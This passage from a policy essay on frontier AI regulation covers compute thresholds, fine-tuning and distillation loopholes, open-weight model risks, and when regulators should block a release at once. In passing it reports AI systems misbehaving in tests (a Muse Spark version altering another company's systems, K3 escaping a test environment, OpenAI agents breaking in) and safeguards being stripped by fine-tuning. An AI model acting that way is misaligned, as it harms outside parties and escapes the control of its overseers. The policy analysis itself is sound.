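| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The time is shorter if the capability first appears just above the threshold. If g is 3, a capability that first takes 2 × 10^26 operations would fall below California's threshold in under eight months.

An older example shows how quickly a smaller model can catch up with a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release. They think the mini models are unlikely to have used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation either model used, so the example can't give a value for g.

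There is also a gap at large companies. In California, a company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but most of its duties concern its frontier models. If the company then builds a smaller model that is just as dangerous, it does not have to publish a risk assessment for that model or report an incident involving it.

A capability may no longer be dangerous by the time models below the threshold have it. Software companies could use the 2.1 years to find and repair the flaws that the first model could exploit. Defences against a new pathogen might take longer to build and distribute, so the same delay could be far too short.

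Legislators could keep the same level of capability covered by dividing the threshold by g each year. If g is 3, California's threshold would fall from 10^26 to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in four years. The law would then cover many small companies whose models are harmless, which California wanted to avoid.

France and Germany, by contrast, wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the figure and letting companies rebut the presumption. Just over eight months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 operations and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would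 spare many of those developers, but it would also cut the time in the example from 4.2 years to 2.1.

A fixed threshold can thus include ordinary models trained with a lot of computation while missing more dangerous models that were trained more efficiently.

Training computation has also become harder to define. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that developers were improving results by letting models reason for longer when answering questions, which uses computation that a training threshold doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, or the computation another model used to produce training data. A company just below the threshold has an obvious interest in leaving these out, and a regulator would need technical staff to challenge it.

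### Copying a model instead of training one

Without waiting for training to get cheaper, a small developer can download a powerful model and modify it with fine-tuning, a short additional round of training. According to MacCarthy, fine-tuning can sometimes remove a model's safeguards in minutes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training through small changes, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

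European law mostly exempts people who modify existing models from the obligations of providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed fallback thresholds of a third of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

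The main rule sets the limit as a fraction of the compute used to train the original model, so it allows the largest modifications to the largest models. If a developer trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, another company could use up to 5 × 10^25 more to modify it without becoming a provider. That is five times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Someone who only wants to remove the safeguards would need a tiny fraction of that compute.

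The rule spares thousands of harmless projects the paperwork required of providers. It would match the risk better if it also covered anyone who deliberately removed the safeguards of a systemic-risk model and distributed the result, regardless of how much computation they used.

The American laws appear to leave the same gap. They classify a model as frontier if the total computation used in its original training and later changes exceeds a threshold. But they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to exceed that threshold. A small company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model would probably not qualify as a frontier developer.

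Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so avoids some of the work of developing the same abilities independently. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The version that takes effect in January 2027 has no such clause, so it covers a distilled model only if the model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

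Distillation may already have produced a leading model. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to make K3. A Moonshot executive had denied such accusations the day before, crediting K3's progress to its own design. ComplexDiscovery reports that some researchers doubted Moonshot had enough time to distill Fable on the alleged scale. If Kratsios is right, distillation can help a developer get close to the frontier, but K3 is an enormous model, so it doesn't show that a small company could do so cheaply.

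### How close are open models, and how safe?

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has since narrowed. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts the lag at six months. It also cites a Stanford report in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. In July, the open model K3 scored 57 on a broader index from the firm Artificial Analysis, about three points behind the strongest closed model.

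Closed developers have released stronger models since then, so the gap may have widened again. They also restrict access to some models. Anthropic, for example, at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its cybersecurity abilities. A general score also doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Even so, six months is much less than the 2.1 years in the example. A developer willing to pay for a very large training run can make a capability publicly available long before a small company could match it below the threshold. For the next few years, the greater danger is therefore more likely to come from large open-weight models, and small companies that modify them, than from small companies training their own.

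The public record of open-weight developers' safety work is patchy. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had published no assessment of its latest open models against its own safety framework, and that the French developer Mistral had a policy for moderating users' inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. CEPS reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 highly vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. These findings concern older models and can't show how carefully the same companies test today.

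In a more recent demonstration, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI used an open-weight Chinese model whose safeguards someone had removed. He told it that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and MacCarthy reports that it answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the instructions would have worked or went beyond what a textbook contains.

The worst known testing incidents in 2026 involved closed models. A closed version of Meta's Muse Spark altered another company's systems. K3 escaped a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers MacCarthy cites, but it did not break into anyone else's systems. So far, there is little reason to think that open models are more likely to misbehave by themselves; they differ from closed models mainly in what other people can do to them after release.

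There is less evidence of actual misuse. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against treating this as proof of safety. They also cited allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's open models in breach of the licence. A licence gives a developer little control once anyone can download the weights.

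The state laws call a risk catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Criminals could therefore use open models for many ordinary crimes without any single incident reaching that threshold.

### Whom should the rules cover?

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating companies instead of models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. A small, efficient model like o3-mini would then fall under the rules because of who built it. A start-up with little revenue but a large research budget would no longer count as small. The rules could also cover dangers unrelated to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

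Ball and Ramakrishnan expected their spending threshold to cover only five to ten American companies. The EU's model evaluation unit is small, and it would learn more from studying ten companies closely than from checking thousands briefly. The leading companies are also likely to encounter new dangers first. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out other regulation, but a spending threshold alone would miss a ten-person company that removes K3's safeguards and publishes the modified model.

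Oktenli, in the Washington Examiner, defends the federal exclusion on different grounds. The developer of a closed model controls it, so a test examines the product that customers will use. After an open release, other people create thousands of modified versions, so the official test result may soon be out of date and give users false confidence. Compulsory tests would also favour large companies that can afford delays and lawyers. Oktenli would prefer to test the systems that people actually run, with their tools, permissions and network access.

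Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Leading American closed models had refused to process the evidence because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hospitals and power companies can run an open model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to a supplier.

By late July, 77 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. Nearly 200 start-ups had separately asked the administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models. Many signatories had a commercial interest, though that doesn't make them wrong about competition. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, and start-ups want cheap alternatives to the big suppliers.

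But MacCarthy points out that the case against banning open models doesn't count against testing them. He sees no reason for Meta to test Muse Spark 1.1 rigorously and then skip the tests for version 1.2 because it plans to publish the weights. He also doesn't accept that removable safeguards justify an exemption, because people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distillation. He would require any capable model sold in the United States to comply with safety rules, which would also give Washington leverage in talks with China.

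MacCarthy probably understates how much easier it is to remove safeguards from open models than from closed ones, whose developers can refuse a fine-tuning request or cancel an account. But that difference strengthens the case for testing open models before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish, because it can't take the weights back afterwards.

To fit the product, the test would have to measure what the model can do after evaluators remove its safeguards. The result would stay useful after other people modified the model, since they would start from at least that level of ability. Oktenli's objection applies much more strongly to a test of whether the original model refuses dangerous requests.

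Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from rules that slow open competitors, though its own models would face the same tests.

Özcan and colleagues go further and would allow a model to be released more widely only as evidence accumulates that the developer can manage the risks. This has the advantage of tying a developer's duties to the danger its model poses, whatever the company's size or the cost of training. Oktenli rejects compulsory government review before release, but even he concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny.

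Someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a full evaluation. If every small developer had to pay for a full evaluation, the cost would recreate the problem the exemptions were meant to solve. A government institute could instead run a short, free screening test on any new model that scores above a set level on public benchmarks. Only developers whose models showed dangerous abilities would need a full evaluation and a safety plan. Small food businesses seem to need inspections more than paperwork, and the same may be true of small AI developers.

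Screening could still miss a capability that nobody thought to test for. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous, and they want regulation partly to find out. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep watching the largest companies closely as well.

### Facts that would change the answer

Much of this disagreement depends on the value of g for dangerous capabilities. Government evaluators could keep a fixed set of tests, such as breaking into a standard corporate network, and record each year the least computation used to train any model that passes. If that figure halves each year, today's thresholds will work for some time. If it falls tenfold each year, they will need replacing within a year or two, and a rule based on company size will soon miss dangerous models too.

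Governments also need to know how much open models add to what attackers could already do. In 2023, researchers led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford called this "marginal risk" and argued that the evidence of added danger was limited. Models have improved greatly since then, so the evidence needs to be reassessed. Cybersecurity agencies could record whether an attacker used an open model, a stolen account for a closed model or no AI, and whether the attack succeeded. If attackers with open models do no better than those with stolen accounts, the case for special restrictions on open models weakens, though both groups might still be more dangerous than attackers without AI.

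An experiment could test Oktenli's claim that test results soon go out of date. Evaluators would measure an open model's abilities before release, with its safeguards removed, and test its most popular modified versions six months later. If those versions could do little more than the original, testing before release would be worthwhile. If they had gained dangerous new abilities, officials would need to test modified versions too, or concentrate on the systems people run.

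Nobody seems to have counted the developers that benefit from each exemption. New York's office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that file statements, but small ones don't have to file. The state could ask every frontier developer for a one-page registration with its revenue, its research spending and the computation used for its largest model. The form would take a start-up an hour or so, and would show whether the revenue threshold protects struggling small companies or a few very well-funded ones.

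## When should a regulator skip the warning?

Suppose a government screening test shows that Larch's next model can break into well-defended corporate networks. The law requires certain safeguards before anyone releases a model this capable. Larch hasn't built them and plans to publish the weights on Friday. An official who followed the usual steps would phone the company, send a letter and allow 30 days to add the safeguards. By then, strangers would have had the model for weeks, and Larch could add the safeguards only to its own copy.

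The main objection to starting with a warning is that the regulator may misjudge the firm. If the resulting harm is small and repairable, the regulator can be stricter next time, but after a catastrophe that is too late.

### A presumption with exceptions

Braithwaite answers that starting at the base of the pyramid is only a presumption. This keeps the theory intact, but officials still have to work out which reasons are compelling enough to override the presumption. Tit-for-tat doesn't help them much, because it means escalating when a firm behaves badly, and an honest, friendly firm can still be about to make a terrible mistake. If Tamarack has misread its own test results in good faith, that is a reason not to fine it, but the regulator still has no reason to let it publish.

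The pyramid puts stopping a product and punishing a company in one sequence, but a regulator can decide on each separately. It could hold Tamarack's model today and never fine the company. Some existing regimes allow this. American meat inspectors can close a plant without notice if it has shipped adulterated food, and the European Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market before anyone has established a violation.

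In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), the legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued that a regulator should consider more than how a firm responded to the last sanction. It should also consider its own resources and constraints, how its tools work together, whether its approach is succeeding, and the firm's attitudes. Where a risk may be catastrophic, they thought, the regulator may have to go straight to more severe sanctions.

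A small agency can issue warnings easily, but a corrective period is useful only if someone checks the repair. The EU's 36-person model evaluation unit, for example, could not follow dozens of repairs closely. For a dangerous model, a small agency may do better to stop the release and make the developer prove that the repair works.

Weighing so many factors makes the regulator less predictable, which weakens Scholz's case for cooperation. A regulator could limit this problem by publishing a short list of violations that lead to an immediate stop.

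### A test for granting time

A corrective window of t days is worth granting when

h × H × t < G

The longest corrective period worth granting is G / (h × H) days, where G is what the regulator gains from cooperation, through fuller disclosure and a faster repair. The daily chance that the unrepaired fault leads to harm that immediate action would have prevented is h, and H is the size of that harm.

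The first case is a late document. Larch has not published a required report on its model's intended uses, and a customer might misuse the model as a result. If the daily chance of that is 1 in 10,000 and the damage would be $1 million, the delay costs the public an expected $100 a day. If a cooperative approach saves $50,000 in legal work and gets the report written sooner, even a window much longer than 30 days would pass the test.

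In the earlier example, Larch wants to publish a model without safeguards. If the regulator only sends a warning, say there is a 1 in 20 chance each day that Larch publishes anyway. Publication would carry a 1% chance of an eventual $10 billion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. Cooperation is worth more here, perhaps $1 million, because Larch's engineers know the model best. But each day of waiting adds $5 million in expected harm.

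| | Chance of harm per day | Size of harm | Gain from cooperation | Longest window worth granting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late document | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $50,000 | 500 days |
| Open release, Larch free to publish | 1 in 20 | $100 million | $1 million | About 5 hours |
| Same model, release on hold | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $1 million | 1,000 days |

The $100 million covers all the harm that might follow publication, including a disaster years later. An official who counted only the harm likely within the 30 days would badly underestimate the harm from waiting, because published weights stay public after the 30 days end.

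A warning can also increase the danger, because a developer that expects an order may hurry to publish, and publishing takes little time once the files are ready. If the warning raised the daily chance of publication to 1 in 2, the longest worthwhile window would shrink to about half an hour.

In the last row, the regulator has ordered Larch not to publish, and the remaining danger is that someone steals the weights. The regulator has skipped the warning but can still give Larch its 30-day corrective period, as long as it comes before the release. A legislature could make this routine by requiring developers of highly capable models to notify the regulator a month before publishing weights. It could also treat publication without the required safeguards as incurable, a category Texas already uses for some violations.

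Many cases fall in between. If Larch sells access to a closed model with faulty monitoring, the regulator can grant a corrective period on condition that Larch disconnects the model from the internet in the meantime. That reduces h, so the engineers get longer to repair the monitoring properly.

Nobody can measure h or H for an AI model with much confidence. For a 30-day window, a tenfold error in h would not change the answer for the late document or the unrestrained release, since their limits would become 50 days and two days respectively. A hundredfold error would change the answer for the late document by reducing its limit to five days. The test is more useful for showing which facts matter than for producing a number. It also considers one violation at a time and so ignores the incentive to wait that a guaranteed window creates, which is why even a harmless delay should carry some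 penalty.

### After the weights are out

Once Larch has published its model, refusing the company a corrective window does little to reduce the danger from that model, because copies stay in circulation whatever the regulator does to Larch. A severe penalty can still deter the next developer, and an order can stop Larch from publishing an improved version. The regulator needs help from other companies to reduce the harm from existing copies.

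Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove the files. Speed matters because anyone who downloads them in the first hours can post them elsewhere or share them directly. A takedown discourages casual users but probably not determined attackers, whom the regulator fears most.

Cloud providers have more influence over very large models. Moonshot's K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a chip widely used in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 12 of them just to hold its parameters. Few criminals own that much hardware. A government could require providers to refuse to run listed models and to check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to run one.

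These controls have gaps, though. Providers do not normally inspect what customers run, and a check for exact copies would miss a model whose parameters had been slightly changed. Foreign providers may not cooperate, some attackers have their own chips, and someone could distil the model into a smaller one that needs much less hardware. A blanket ban would also hurt defenders.

So the regulator should also warn the likely victims. If evaluators know which kinds of software flaw the model can exploit, they can tell software companies before attackers find the flaws, and the regulator could make Larch pay for some of that work. These measures are much less effective than recalling the model would be, but they lower the chance of a disaster.

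### Who could block a model under the federal bills?

Congress has not yet given American officials an explicit power to stop a dangerous model, but several proposals would. The most detailed is the July version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the bill's emergency powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

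Two narrower bills take other approaches. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make federal testing a condition of release (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Politico published the draft in October, and The Next Web described its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

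| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | Without notice if the risk is too imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator, by withholding approval | Evaluation by independent verifiers | No release before approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger; "serious and immediate danger" for an emergency order | Before release, or by emergency order |
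| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Potential for catastrophic harm | By emergency order |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Nobody has to decide; the ban is automatic | Developer has not complied with federal testing | Immediately, with fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the court rules |

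The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to the approach that follows from the test. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and would normally come with notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the risk was too imminent. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

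Much would depend on how officials and courts read the word "imminent". The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm from certain causes. An official could argue that a model poses a "present" risk today even if any disaster is years away. A judge might reply that this makes "imminent" meaningless. For an open-weight release, the broad reading makes more sense, because the last chance to act may come long before the harm. Congress could settle the argument by specifying that an irreversible step towards a catastrophe counts as imminent.

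Vague terms can delay enforcement for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The July text lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. But the developer could publish the resulting transparency report at the same time as the weights, so the government might learn of the danger too late to use its emergency power. Requiring the report 30 days before the release would fix this.

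The emergency power also has much the same coverage gaps as the California and New York laws, for efficiently trained models and modified copies, because it uses the same compute threshold. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Independent verifiers would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. For smaller developers, the Secretary would have to rely on other sources, including the companies' own incident reports.

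Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated version on 19 November. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If the newer approach survives, a federal power to block models would apply on top of the fines in California, New York and Illinois instead of replacing them.

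#### If the government runs out of time

Under an emergency-order system, a developer can release a model unless an official acts, whereas the MONITOR Act requires an official's approval before release. The difference is greatest when the government is slow or short-staffed, because a backlog lets dangerous models through under an emergency-order system but delays harmless ones under the MONITOR Act.

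The Institute for Security and Technology criticises an OpenAI policy blueprint on this point. The blueprint would require a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids that weakness for developers that refuse to take part in evaluation, but a developer could take part without passing.

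Requiring approval makes more sense for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a mistake. Congress could require approval only to publish the weights of a model that has shown dangerous abilities in screening, and use emergency orders for the rest. The Kill Switch Act might unintentionally have a similar effect. No developer can shut down published copies, so applying the Act's shutdown duty to open-weight models would in practice forbid their release.

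The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, which would give the government the earliest view of a model. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would make a dangerous jump between tests less likely. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model as targeted. That power would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill would take 18 months to take effect. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, capabilities that only closed models have when the bill passes could be public for a year before the evaluators start work. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would have much less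 information for deciding which one.

### What skipping the warning costs

Officials will sometimes hold back a safe model. Suppose each day of delay costs Larch and its customers $500,000, and releasing the model would cause an expected $100 million of harm if the regulator's suspicion is right and none if it is wrong. A seven-day hold costs $3.5 million, so it is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 3.5% chance of being right. For a 45-day hold, the chance must be more than 22.5%, and for a 90-day hold, more than 45%.

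A regulator can therefore impose a brief hold on weak evidence, but needs better evidence to extend it. This supports the FRONTIER Act's progression from a preliminary determination to a written finding, although 45 days seems long for the preliminary stage. The calculation assumes that a hold prevents the harm, so officials must use the time to test the model and get it fixed.

The risk of political misuse is harder to quantify. The Secretary of Commerce serves the president, who may have friends and enemies among AI companies. An administration could delay a critic's model on weak evidence, and a delay of a few weeks might let a rival take the market. The unexplained export-control action of June 2026 shows why companies might worry.

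The July FRONTIER Act would require each order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could still claim to be acting for some other reason.

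Anthropic's draft protects companies more by requiring the government to convince a court first. This can be quick, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, usually for up to 14 days. But a judge who knows little about AI would have to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence in that time. If even a short hold required proof of imminent catastrophe, the government would often lose before it finished its tests. A reasonable compromise would let an official impose a seven-day hold without a judge's approval and require that approval for anything longer.

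The loss of candour may be the most serious drawback. An engineer at Larch who finds a dangerous capability now has to consider that reporting it could stop the launch. A promise not to fine the company helps only a little, because a 30-day hold that costs $500,000 a day has the same effect as a $15 million penalty. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues for independent monitors inside AI companies. They would make concealment harder, but staff might become guarded around monitors whose findings can halt their work.

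The regulator could reduce this cost by first testing the systems of companies that report a danger voluntarily. If that shortened Larch's hold to seven days, and Larch bore the whole cost, an honest report would cost it $3.5 million. With a one in five chance of being caught hiding the danger, getting caught would have to cost Larch more than $17.5 million for reporting to be cheaper. The July FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking its reporting rules is up to $1 million a day for each violation, which would pass that figure after 18 days of silence if a court imposed the maximum.
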